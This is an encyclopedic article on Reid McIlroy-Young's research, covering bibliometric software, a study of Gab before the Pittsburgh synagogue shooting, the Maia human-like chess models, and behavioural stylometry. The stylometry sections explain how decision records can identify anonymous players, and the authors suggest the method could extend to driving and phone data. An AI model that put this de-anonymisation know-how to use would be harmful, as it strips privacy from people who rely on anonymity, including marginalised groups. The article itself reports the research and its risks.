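# Reid McIlroy-Young: career and research, from computational social science to Maia chess and Harvard

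## Waterloo, Chicago and the early work in computational social science

Reid McIlroy-Young is a Canadian computer scientist best known for Maia, a chess program that predicts the moves people make instead of searching for the best ones. His research began in computational social science, which uses large digital records and computer models to study social behaviour. He studied mathematical physics at the University of Waterloo in Ontario and took a master's degree at the University of Chicago. He then moved to the University of Toronto for a doctorate in computer science, and later became a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard.

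The public record of McIlroy-Young's career consists mostly of papers. NetLab's undated profile, *Reid McIlroy-Young*, lists his degrees in order but without years, and his GitHub page lists his Harvard post without a start date. Two publication lists, dblp's *Reid McIlroy-Young* and ML Anthology's *McIlroy-Young, Reid*, give firmer dates.

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Mathematical physics at Waterloo; start of the software package metaknowledge | Degree years not given; the software's own citation is from 2015 |
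| Master's degree in computational social science at Chicago | Year not given; between 2015 and mid-2019 |
| Journal article on metaknowledge | 2017 |
| Doctorate in computer science at Toronto | Start and finish not given; a Toronto affiliation appears in print in July 2019 |
| First Maia paper | 2020 |
| Postdoctoral post at Harvard | Start not given |
| Latest paper in the lists | 2026 |

### Records of behaviour

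Surveys and interviews require someone to decide in advance what to ask. Computational social science adds the traces people leave while doing something else, such as a social network post, a citation in an article or a move in an online game. They are far more numerous than survey answers, and they record what people did, which may differ from what they remember or choose to report. They also have gaps, because nobody designed them for research.

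A researcher can count such records or train a model on them. During training, the model receives part of a record, such as a chess position or a sentence with a word missing, and predicts the player's move or the missing word. The training program compares the prediction with the record and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its next prediction in a similar case is closer. After enough rounds, the model reproduces regularities in what people do, including their habits and errors. The program scores predictions by how well they match the record, regardless of whether the move was good or the sentence true, so the model imitates the people whose records the researcher chooses.

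### From a Waterloo seminar to Knowledge Lab

According to NetLab, the website of Waterloo's Networks Lab, McIlroy-Young was a mathematical physics student when he took a seminar with John McLevey and became interested in social networks and the sociology of science, which studies who scientists work with and whose work gets attention. After the seminar, the two began writing metaknowledge, a library of reusable code for the programming language Python. That work made McIlroy-Young the lab's first official developer.

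He took his master's degree at Chicago's Knowledge Lab, which the sociologist James Evans founded. Evans (2020), in *James Evans CV 2019*, dates the lab to 2013 and the university's master's programme in computational social science to 2015, so McIlroy-Young cannot have entered the programme before then. The lab's subject was close to what he already knew. Evans and Foster (2011), in *Metaknowledge*, had reviewed research that mines electronic archives for "knowledge about knowledge", including how collaboration networks and institutional prestige shape science. The Waterloo package has the same name as that article, but it may not have been named after it.

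Little else is on record about the Chicago period. The NetLab profile lists no thesis title or supervisor. McLevey wrote a series of tutorials for the package. The first contains computer output from 29 August 2017, and in the next he describes McIlroy-Young as a former student who was by then a graduate student at Chicago. Both are on the University of Waterloo website.

### metaknowledge

Databases of academic literature let users download thousands of records as text files, but the formats differ, and the files need considerable processing before they can be analysed as networks. *Introducing metaknowledge* (McLevey and McIlroy-Young, 2017), published in the *Journal of Informetrics*, presents a package for doing this. The package accepts files from Web of Science, Scopus, PubMed and ProQuest's dissertation database, as well as grant data from some funding agencies. According to its documentation,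 it can handle several million records. McLevey is the first author of the article, but the software citation in the documentation lists McIlroy-Young first, followed by McLevey and Jillian Anderson.

A bibliographic record describes a publication in tagged fields but does not contain its text. In Web of Science files, TI marks the title, PY the year, SO the journal and TC the number of citations the work has received. A record can also include the publication's reference list. According to its *Overview*, metaknowledge turns each entry into a "Record" and groups the entries in a "RecordCollection". Providers use different tags, so a small set of common ones works across all of them. A separate "Citation" object splits each reference into its parts, which makes it easier to tell when two articles cite the same work.

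From a collection the package builds networks of nodes (papers, people, journals) and links between them. Four invented papers are enough to show how.

| Paper | Year | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2010 | Ahmed, Brown | none of the four |
| P2 | 2012 | Brown, Chen | P1 |
| P3 | 2015 | Brown, Chen | P1, P2 |
| P4 | 2016 | Diaz | P1, P2 |

In the *citation network*, an arrow runs from each paper to every paper it cites. Three of the five arrows end at P1 and two at P2, so P1 is the most cited work in the set. The *co-citation network* links two works whenever a later paper cites both. P3 and P4 each cite P1 and P2, so the link between P1 and P2 has a weight of 2. Researchers often take such a link as a sign that two works belong to the same scholarly discussion, even if their authors never met. Bibliographic coupling links the citing papers instead. The guide *Visualizing research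 networks* defines two papers as linked when they cite the same source, and measures the strength of the link by the number of references they share, which is two for P3 and P4.

In the *co-author network*, each node is a person. Ahmed and Brown share a link of weight 1, Brown and Chen share a link of weight 2, and Diaz has no links. Brown has worked with two of the three other people, so Brown's degree centrality is 2/3. Betweenness centrality measures the share of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Brown is on the only path between Ahmed and Chen, one of the three pairs that don't include Brown, so Brown's betweenness centrality is 1/3.

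Real networks need pruning to be readable. In metaknowledge's *Making a network*, a co-citation network of 89 journals has 1,383 links. Keeping only those with weights from 3 to 10, and dropping links from a journal to itself, leaves 466. Pruning can also change the results. In the four-paper example, keeping only pairs who wrote together at least twice removes Ahmed, so Brown is no longer a go-between. McLevey applies that threshold in his tutorial and warns that a real research project would call for different decisions.

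The tutorials apply all this to 8,140 records from journals of information science and bibliometrics, a field that grew from 267 publications in 2005 to 643 in 2014. In the pruned co-author network of 265 people, Mike Thelwall has the highest degree centrality, 0.098, or 26 co-authors. Loet Leydesdorff has fewer co-authors, 21, but a much higher betweenness centrality, 0.755 against Thelwall's 0.217. This means that about three-quarters of the shortest paths between other researchers run through Leydesdorff.

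The package's quick summary lists a 2005 article by J. E. Hirsch as the most-cited work, while sorting the same collection by the TC field puts Leo Egghe's article on the g-index first. The results differ because Hirsch published in a general science journal outside the collection. His article can appear only through other papers' reference lists, and sorting by TC covers only the articles inside the collection.

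The same summary shows how much the results depend on the data. Its ranking of top authors lists "Rousseau, Ronald" separately from "Rousseau, R", and "Glanzel, Wolfgang" separately from "Glanzel, W", though these are presumably two people, each under two spellings. The package also estimates authors' gender from names and birth records. For 2013 and 2014 it returned 506 women, 1,349 men and 1,361 unknown. Because more than two-fifths of the cases are unknown, any ratio of women to men depends on an assumption about their gender.

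*Interdisciplinarity and insularity in the diffusion of knowledge* (McLevey, Graham, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2018), published in *Scientometrics*, examines whether philosophers of science gain or lose standing in their own field when they engage with others. Sixty-one research assistants disambiguated the author names by hand. The study uses exponential random graph models, which estimate what makes a link between two nodes more likely while accounting for how links depend on one another (papers on one topic tend to cite the same cluster of work). Philosophers of science did publish across disciplines, but they tended not to cite other philosophers' work when it appeared in journals outside the field. Citations from other disciplines had no meaningful effect on citations within philosophy of science. The result concerns one field and its links with 11 groups of disciplines, and McLevey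 and colleagues argue against general claims about disciplinary boundaries.

These two articles and the Gab study below are the only publications from before 2020 that dblp lists for McIlroy-Young. A 2025 Ecosyste.ms listing, *metaknowledge*, dates the package's latest release to more than four years earlier but still counts 796 downloads in a month.

### The Gab study

At Toronto, McIlroy-Young moved from studying scientists to studying users of Gab, a social network similar to Twitter but with very little moderation. Gab had drawn many members of the alt-right, a loose far-right movement. He worked with Ashton Anderson, whose research, according to CS-Can/Info-Can's *Ashton Anderson*, is in computational social science and includes measuring political polarization online. On 27 October 2018, a Gab user killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. In *From "Welcome New Gabbers"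 to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting*, McIlroy-Young and Anderson (2019) traced the platform's history up to that day and asked whether the attacker had stood out beforehand. The four-page paper appeared in July 2019 at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media.

They collected the data with a crawler, a program that started from the accounts Gab recommended to newcomers and followed lists of followers to find more. Over six weeks it gathered 748,000 users and 30.5 million posts, about half of them reposts, dating from August 2016 to October 2018. The attack happened during the crawl. The crawler had collected 95% of the network when Gab went offline for a week, and it finished within a day of the site's return. They treat the data as Gab's complete history, which is nearly right, but a crawler of this kind misses accounts with no ties to the rest and anything users deleted before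 it could be collected.

To describe the language of Gab, they first compared how often each word occurs there and in a large sample of web text from 2006, taking the logarithm of the ratio. "Globalists", a word with an anti-Semitic history, scores 7.5, which makes it roughly 1,800 times as common on Gab. "Shipping", which is less common there, scores −3.5. Some of the differences reflect when the texts were written. The highest score belongs to "twitter", the name of a company that barely existed in 2006. They repeated the test against Reddit comments from November 2017 and found similar results, but the words that stood out included "parkland", and the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, happened three months after those comments.

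The second method did involve training a model on records of behaviour, in this case all Gab posts. McIlroy-Young and Anderson used word2vec, a program that learns to predict words from the words around them and so gives each word a position in a mathematical space, where words with similar uses lie close together. They compared each word's 100 nearest neighbours in this space with its neighbours in a standard model of Google News. The two models shared 60 neighbours for "husband", 59 for "two", and none for "Donald", "maga" or "isis". The neighbours of "jew" were mostly neutral terms in the Google News model and slurs in the Gab model.

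To track change over time, they chose each month's most frequent three-word phrase that had not already represented an earlier month. The early phrases are greetings such as "welcome new gabbers". French and German phrases appear in the summer of 2017, and by early 2018 most of the phrases concern alt-right politics, including the QAnon conspiracy theory. One phrase a month leaves out most of what millions of posts contain, but a separate count of anti-Semitic terms is consistent with this shift, with one unambiguous slur rising steeply after July 2017.

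The attacker's account was ordinary in its number of posts, reposts and followers. The paper ranks 73,475 active users by the share of their posts that contained anti-Semitic terms, and he came 610th. This top 1% ranking was a real warning sign, but a threshold set at his level would also have flagged 609 other users. The paper concludes that identifying him in advance "might not have been straightforward". The evidence supports this only for word counts, which do not distinguish threats from insults and give no special weight to his references to the synagogue he later attacked. The share of such posts is also only a rough guide to who was "more extreme", as the paper describes the accounts ranked above him.

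### What carried over

The clearest link to the later work is Anderson, who co-authored the first Maia paper and every chess paper by McIlroy-Young listed on dblp and ML Anthology. There is also some continuity of purpose. Chess Programming Wiki's *Reid McIlroy-Young* describes him as a doctoral student who applies machine learning to social science questions, and then mentions Maia. On GitHub he displays metaknowledge alongside the Maia projects, whose main program learned from millions of human games. None of these sources includes his own account of why he moved from social networks to chess, so the idea that one project led to the other is an inference. The Gab study used a model as a tool to compare word use in two bodies of text, whereas in Maia predicting a person's next action became the aim.

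## The Toronto doctorate and the Maia chess engine

After the Gab study, McIlroy-Young worked mainly on chess. The public record gives no title for his doctoral thesis, but he had probably finished his doctorate by the end of 2024. University and Microsoft pages from 2021 call him a PhD student. A paper from May 2024 lists him at Toronto with a Harvard email address, and another from later that year lists him at Harvard.

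*To err is not just human* (University of Toronto, 2021) describes the chess work as a collaboration between McIlroy-Young and Ashton Anderson, then an assistant professor, with Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and Siddhartha Sen of Microsoft Research. It does not call Anderson his supervisor, but Anderson is the last author of their chess papers, a position usually given to the senior researcher. Anderson and Kleinberg had already published a study of human error in chess with Sendhil Mullainathan in 2017. It is less clear how Sen joined, though Anderson held a Microsoft Research award. Microsoft's *Project Maia* page lists the same four people as the team.

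### Engines, search and ratings

A chess engine scores positions and uses the scores to choose a move. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the 2020 version, human experts wrote the scoring rules. Stockfish searches a branching tree of legal moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side plays its best move. The depth of the search is the number of ply it looks ahead, where one ply is a single move by one player.

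Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It scores positions with a neural network instead of handwritten rules. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. The network starts with random moves and improves by playing against itself.

A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and a win against a stronger opponent raises it more. On Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the data for Maia, the average rating in 2020 was 1525. About 5% of players were below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

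### Does a weakened engine play like a weaker person?

Engines became too strong to be enjoyable opponents, so chess sites weakened them, usually by limiting how far ahead they searched. Lichess offered eight strength levels. A weakened engine may lose as often as a 1200-rated player without playing the same moves. Two people can have the same rating even if one overlooks knight attacks and the other mishandles endgames.

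Players had long suspected that weakened engines didn't feel human, but few people had measured whether this was true. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) made this a prediction task, in which the goal was to predict the move a person played from a given position in a real game. They sorted Lichess games by rating into nine bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, using only games in which both players were in the same bin. They drew 10,000 test games for each bin, then removed the first 10 ply, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per bin.

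Maia reuses AlphaZero's type of network with three changes:

- It learns from human games instead of games against itself. Each of the nine models trained on 12 million games from one rating bin.
- It receives the previous 12 ply as well as the current position. This added about 3 percentage points to its accuracy.
- It does no tree search. The network's most probable move is the prediction. Adding even a short search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, presumably because looking ahead finds good moves that the person missed.

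This makes Maia a classifier, a model that picks one answer from a set of options, here the legal moves. According to its abstract, McIlroy-Young's talk at the 2021 Microsoft Research Summit (McIlroy-Young, 2021, *Research talk*) would cover where classification had done better than reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaZero.

### What a prediction curve shows

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, Leela at most 46%, and the Maia models between 46% and nearly 53%. The table shows where some of the models did best. Leela's ratings are internal and not comparable with Lichess ratings.

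| Model | Rating bin it predicts best | Accuracy in that bin |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

The models differ more tellingly in how their accuracy changes across the nine bins, from the weakest players to the strongest. Maia 1500, which learned only from players rated 1500 to 1599, is most accurate in the 1700 bin, where 52.2% of its 500,000 predictions are correct. Its accuracy falls on both sides of that bin. Stockfish at depth 15 has no such peak, and its accuracy rises by about 5 percentage points from the 1100 bin to the 1900 bin. Leela 2700's accuracy is nearly constant, at about 40% in the 1100, 1500 and 1900 bins.

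A curve that rises throughout suggests that the engine matches people mostly when they play well. Limiting Stockfish's depth does not change this. The strongest version of Stockfish best predicts the moves of even a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than the player does. So the answer to the paper's question is no, because a shallower search makes the engine weaker without making it more like a weak human.

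The Maia models' accuracy peaks near their training levels, but most peaks are one bin too high, and Maia 1500's is two. A likely reason is that stronger players are easier to predict, which would pull every peak upwards. Siu and Istead (2026) later found in *UniMaia* that their own model's accuracy generally rose with the ratings of both players.

Learning from human games matters more than picking the right level. Maia 1900 has the lowest score of any Maia model when it predicts 1100-rated players, but it still matches 46% of their moves, which equals Leela's best result in any rating bin. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of what they learned is common to players across the rating range.

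### Predicting blunders

The paper's second task was to predict whether the player's next move would be a blunder, meaning a move that lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. The researchers converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning by checking how often people won from positions with each score. They trained a separate network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves.

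This network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the remaining time and Stockfish's score of the position. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, was right 56.4% and 63.0% of the time in the same two cases.

Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. Blunders are less common in real games, so a smaller share of the network's warnings would be right. Suppose that one move in ten is a blunder and that the network is 71.7% accurate on both blunders and other moves. In 1,000 moves, it would correctly flag 72 of the 100 blunders and wrongly flag 255 of the 900 other moves, so only about 22% of its warnings would be right.

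Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than 10 times, the best network was 76.9% accurate at predicting whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. These positions come almost entirely from the beginning and end of games, because positions in the middle rarely repeat.

### What "alignment" means in this work

In the title of the 2020 paper, "aligning" means matching human decisions one by one. In AI safety, the word usually means making a system pursue the goals or values people want it to have. A system can be perfectly aligned in the first sense and not at all in the second. A Maia model that matched every decision would make every blunder its players make, and a model trained the same way on records of dishonest negotiators would learn to be dishonest.

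The team had a practical reason for imitating human players. The University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence* (2021) gives their starting question as "what if we aimed the AI at the human playing chess?" Both university articles quote Anderson, who argued that Maia could tell players which of their mistakes were typical of their level and worth working on. Neither quotes McIlroy-Young. The closest thing to a statement from him is the abstract of his Microsoft talk, written in the third person, which describes "creating agents that better understand human behavior" as a first step in aligning AI with people. The experiments support this modest claim if "understand" means "predict", but they did not test whether anyone learned more from Maia than from an ordinary engine.

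### Maia-2: one model for every level

Nine separate models can give inconsistent predictions across rating levels. The 1300 model may predict the right move, the 1400 model a terrible mistake, and the 1500 model the right move again. A teaching program needs predictions that change more smoothly from one level to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024), which McIlroy-Young co-authored, replaced the nine models with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input.

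Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each. A network similar to the original Maia's turns the board into a set of features. The model then applies attention, a calculation that decides how much weight each feature gets. In ordinary attention, each feature produces a "query", and the model compares it with "keys" from all the features to set the weights. Maia-2 changes the query from Q to

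Q* = Q + (eₐ ⊕ eₒ)W*

where eₐ and eₒ are the vectors for the player and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a learned table of numbers that converts the result into the form of a query. The same board can therefore lead to different weights, and different moves, at 1200 and at 1900.

Maia-2 was trained on 169 million games. Its average accuracy over three groups of players was 53.25%, against 51.39% for Maia 1500, the best single Maia model on that average. This comparison favors Maia-2, which takes each player's rating as input, while Maia 1500 is fixed at one level. Picking the best of the three Maia models tested for each group gives an average of 52.43%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. Siu and Istead always used the Maia model closest to the player's rating and still found a gain of 1.7 to 1.9 points, so the improvement is real, but its size depends on the test.

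The change in consistency was much larger. Tang and colleagues call a position "monotonic" if the predicted probability of the correct move rises with every step in rating. Maia-2's predictions met this standard for 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original models. The test is strict, since a position fails if the probability dips even slightly at any step. The curves describe different people at different ratings, so an individual player need not pass through each level's average habits while improving.

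The researchers also ran a randomised experiment on Lichess, in which people who challenged the program played either Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia. This suggests that the new model was no less enjoyable to play, but rematch rates do not measure learning.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about whether Maia-2 models what a weak player knows. The researchers studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal numbers. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the model's final layer to pick the best move, its accuracy at the lowest ratings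 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore still contained most of the information needed for the better move when it blundered. A beginner who misses a threat may not have seen it at all, so the same mistake can have different causes in the person and the model.

### Playing alongside a weaker partner

Predicting a weaker player's moves is not the same as being a good partner for that player. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested partnership directly, using two forms of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. Maia 1100 was the weak partner on both sides. One team had Leela as its strong partner, and the other had one of three new agents:

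- The *tree agent* adds tree search to Maia, so it plans around the moves a 1100-rated player is likely to make.
- The *expector* calculates its team's average chance of winning over the next few moves, taking into account who might play them.
- The *attuned agent* is Leela after further training on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

The expector might reject the strongest move. In an invented example, a sharp attack gives a 90% chance of winning if the strong partner moves next but 30% if the weak one does, while a quiet move gives 75% and 65%. If a fair coin decides who moves next, the attack averages 60% and the quiet move 70%, so the expector would play the quiet move, while Leela would attack.

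The scores below count a draw as half a win, so 50% means an even match. The last column shows scores in ordinary chess against Leela, without partners.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
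| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in the team games and lost badly to it in ordinary chess, so being a good partner is a different skill from playing well. The last row shows that imitation alone was not enough, since Maia resembled its partner most closely of all the agents but lost heavily.

The compatible agents gained by setting traps for the weak player on the other team as well as by helping their partners. A version of the expector that could only set traps scored 62.5%, compared with 57.0% for one that could only help its partner. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse on average, and it won partly because its opponents made larger mistakes.

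The skill also transferred poorly to a very different partner. Agents designed for Maia lost when their weak partner was a shallow version of Stockfish similar in strength to Maia. Hamade and colleagues did not test the agents with human partners, which they name as the next step.

### Human-like chess models in 2025 and 2026

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced Allie, which overtook Maia-2 as the best predictor of human moves. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text, and also predicts how long people think and when they resign. It searches more in positions where a person would think longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average.

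Anderson's group took back the lead in 2026 with Maia-3, but McIlroy-Young is not an author. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared the main models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
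| Original Maia, nearest rating level | 51.6% |

Some of the progress came from restoring the game's earlier moves, which Maia-2 had dropped. Tang and colleagues left them out to reduce the computation needed for training, judging that they had little effect on people's decisions. Monroe and colleagues found that supplying the previous seven positions improved accuracy substantially. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured a gain of 5.24 points from the last 20 moves and a further 2.38 from the clock. Otter's overall accuracy of 55.23% was measured on a different set of games, so it cannot be ranked against Maia-3's.

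Maia-3 does not take the clock as input and, like the original Maia, was not trained on moves made in a time scramble. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) credited Maia-3 with the best move-matching accuracy reported so far. They kept its basic design and added the time left to each player and the pace of recent moves as inputs. To isolate the effect of the clock, they trained two nearly identical models, one with the clock as input and one without. The model with the clock was 0.73 points more accurate overall, and 2.45 points more accurate when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. In those positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model with the clock and 9.5% for the model without it.

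## From skill levels to individual people

The original Maia models predict what players at a given rating level tend to do, but a coach would also want to know what one particular player does. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether individuals differ enough for a model to learn one player's behavior, and they expected the answer to be no. They first posted the paper as "Learning Personalized Models of Human Behavior in Chess", and the results below come from the version they published in 2022 at KDD, a data mining conference.

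### Fine-tuning on one player's games

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. The researchers fine-tuned Maia 1900 on one person's games at a time, which gave them a separate model for each player. The choice of starting Maia model made little difference, although they had assumed that a 1500-rated player's model should start from Maia 1500. Starting from random weights gave worse results, and so did holding part of the network fixed.

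The main test covered 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games on Lichess. Each personal model trained on 80% of the player's games and predicted moves from another 10%, leaving out the first 10 ply of each game. On average, the personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best standard Maia model for the same player. The improvement was smaller for players with fewer games.

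| Games played | Nearest standard Maia | Personal model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on only 1,000 games made the model worse, probably because of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training games that do not recur in later ones.

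The personal models were still ahead at ply 30, by which point only 0.02% of the test positions had occurred in the player's training games, so memorised openings do not explain the gain. The personal models also predicted both good moves and blunders better than the standard models did. The researchers suggest using this for teaching, because a blunder that the personal model predicts and the standard one does not is probably a habit of that player, and so worth working on. They did not test this with learners, and their early attempts to model grandmasters brought no similar gain.

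### How a small gain identifies a player

A gain of 4 or 5 points is enough to tell players apart. The researchers took 100 games by an unknown player from the group of 400, ran all 400 personal models on them, and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98% of the time with whole games, 95% without the first 10 ply, and 55% without the first 30.

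Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and every other model 50%. Over 4,000 moves, or roughly 100 games, the right model scores about 2,200 and the others about 2,000. If the moves are independent of one another, chance typically shifts each score by only about 32, so a wrong model will rarely win. The paper proves a general version of this. The right model comes first with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves m satisfies

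m > (24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

where n is the number of players and ε is the right model's relative advantage, here 0.1. For 400 players and a 90% chance of success, about 19,900 moves are enough. This is a cautious bound, and the experiments needed far fewer. Because n enters only through its logarithm, a hundred times as many players would raise the bound only to about 31,000 moves, provided the advantage stayed the same. A large crowd therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

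The method was also 98.9% accurate when it used only blunders, compared with 98.3% when it used all moves. The researchers take this as a sign that mistakes are the most revealing moves, but in a group of 400, the difference is only two or three players.

### Behavioural stylometry

Training a model for every candidate is slow and takes thousands of games per person. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which the team had presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2021, uses a single network for everyone. Stylometry traditionally identifies authors from their writing, and the paper extends it to identifying people from their decisions. It adapts a method for recognising speakers by voice:

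1. The network receives the board before and after each of the player's moves and turns each pair into 320 numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the moves of one game into a "game vector" of 512 numbers.
3. The average of a person's game vectors is that person's "player vector".

During training, the network processes 20 games from each of 40 players at a time. The training program compares each game vector with all 40 player vectors and gives each pair a similarity score S, based on the angle between the two vectors. It then calculates a penalty for the game:

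L = −S(own player) + ln Σ exp S(each player)

With two players, if the correct player gets a score of 3 and the other gets 1, the penalty is 0.13. If both get 2, the penalty rises to 0.69. Lowering the penalty moves a person's games closer together and other people's games farther away. The main network trained on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players.

To identify someone, the researchers computed a player vector from 100 anonymous games and looked for the closest match among the candidates, each represented by 100 known games. The network needed no extra training to identify new players, and it was about as accurate on them as on the players in its training data.

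Many players repeat the same openings, which could make the task too easy, so the researchers removed the first 15 moves of each game in most tests. They also built a simple baseline that compares only each player's first five remaining moves.

| Test | Candidates | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole games | 2,844 | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| First 15 moves removed | 2,844 | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| First 15 moves removed, all players in the data | 41,184 | 54% | 8.5% |
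| First 15 moves removed, top-ranked players | 2,157 | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| First 15 moves removed, the 400 players with personal models | 400 | 95.3% | 47.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 98% accuracy, but openings alone are enough for 93%, so the 86% accuracy without openings is better evidence of a personal style. In the last test, the older method of comparing personal models scored only 55.2%.

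Some trace of the opening remains even after 15 moves are removed. The player vectors of top-ranked players still clustered by their favourite first move. When the researchers split one person's games by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the vectors for the two halves were on average as far apart as those of two different people. An opening shapes the pawn structure for much of the game, so the network is probably still using the opening. Skill differences matter less. Among players rated close to 1900, accuracy was 92.6%, though this narrower group also had fewer candidates to choose from.

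### The privacy risk

"We didn't quite believe the results," McIlroy-Young told *Science* in January 2022, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Unmasks Anonymous Chess Players, Posing Privacy Risks*. He said that, with changes, the system could do the same for poker. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI unmasks anonymous chess players, posing privacy risks* (2022), Alexandra Wood saw the study as part of a larger problem: "Privacy threats are growing rapidly."

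Many serious players keep a second account to try out ideas unseen, and the method could link it to their main one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues worry more about other kinds of records, such as driving or mobile phone movements, and about marginalised people, who often have the most to gain from anonymity. They suggest that a chess player could hide by using different openings on each account, but concede that this puts the burden on the person at risk.

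Identification was somewhat easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because the unknown player was always among the candidates. An investigator often couldn't be sure of that, and accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates. Someone who already suspects a few hundred people is much closer to the test conditions. The researchers argue that it is better to measure the risk in chess, where exposure does little harm, before someone tries the same thing elsewhere. The argument is reasonable, but publishing the method also makes such an attempt easier.

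### Twenty games instead of 5,000

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), Tang, Jiao and colleagues, including McIlroy-Young, set out to model players with fewer games. They published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Their system, Maia4All, builds on Maia-2 but learns a vector for each person instead of each rating category. The researchers first chose 1,100 "prototype" players with long records, 100 from each category, and trained the whole model on up to about 2,500 games from each so that it learned how individuals differ. For a new player, they then fixed the shared model and adjusted only that player's vector of 128 numbers, which limits overfitting.

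Because the starting point for that vector matters, a separate network compares the newcomer's games with those of the prototypes and takes a weighted average of the most similar prototypes' vectors. For example, if prototype A has a weight of 0.7 and prototype B has a weight of 0.3, the starting vector is 0.7A + 0.3B. Recognising a resemblance is easier than predicting moves, so a few games are enough for a useful first guess.

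The researchers tested the system on 110 players it had not seen before, using 20 games from each.

| Method | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-2, no personal data | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, fine-tuned directly | 51.89% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% |

The earlier method needed 5,000 games to achieve the same 1.8-point gain, which is the basis for the claim that Maia4All needs 250 times less data. That ratio applies only to a gain of this size. With 500 games, Maia4All reached 53.65%, a gain of 2.2 points, while the earlier method gained 4 or more points for people with at least 20,000 games. Maia4All also still depends on long records from the prototypes, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge could rule it out in newer fields.

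Needing less data also makes players easier to identify. Given about 20 games, the matching network picked the right player out of the 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time. It had trained on those same players, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 2021 results.

The results for writing were weaker. The researchers adapted a language model to 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and then to 30 new ones. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each new author, starting from similar prototypes improved predictions for 22 of the 30 and worsened them for eight, and the average improvement was small.

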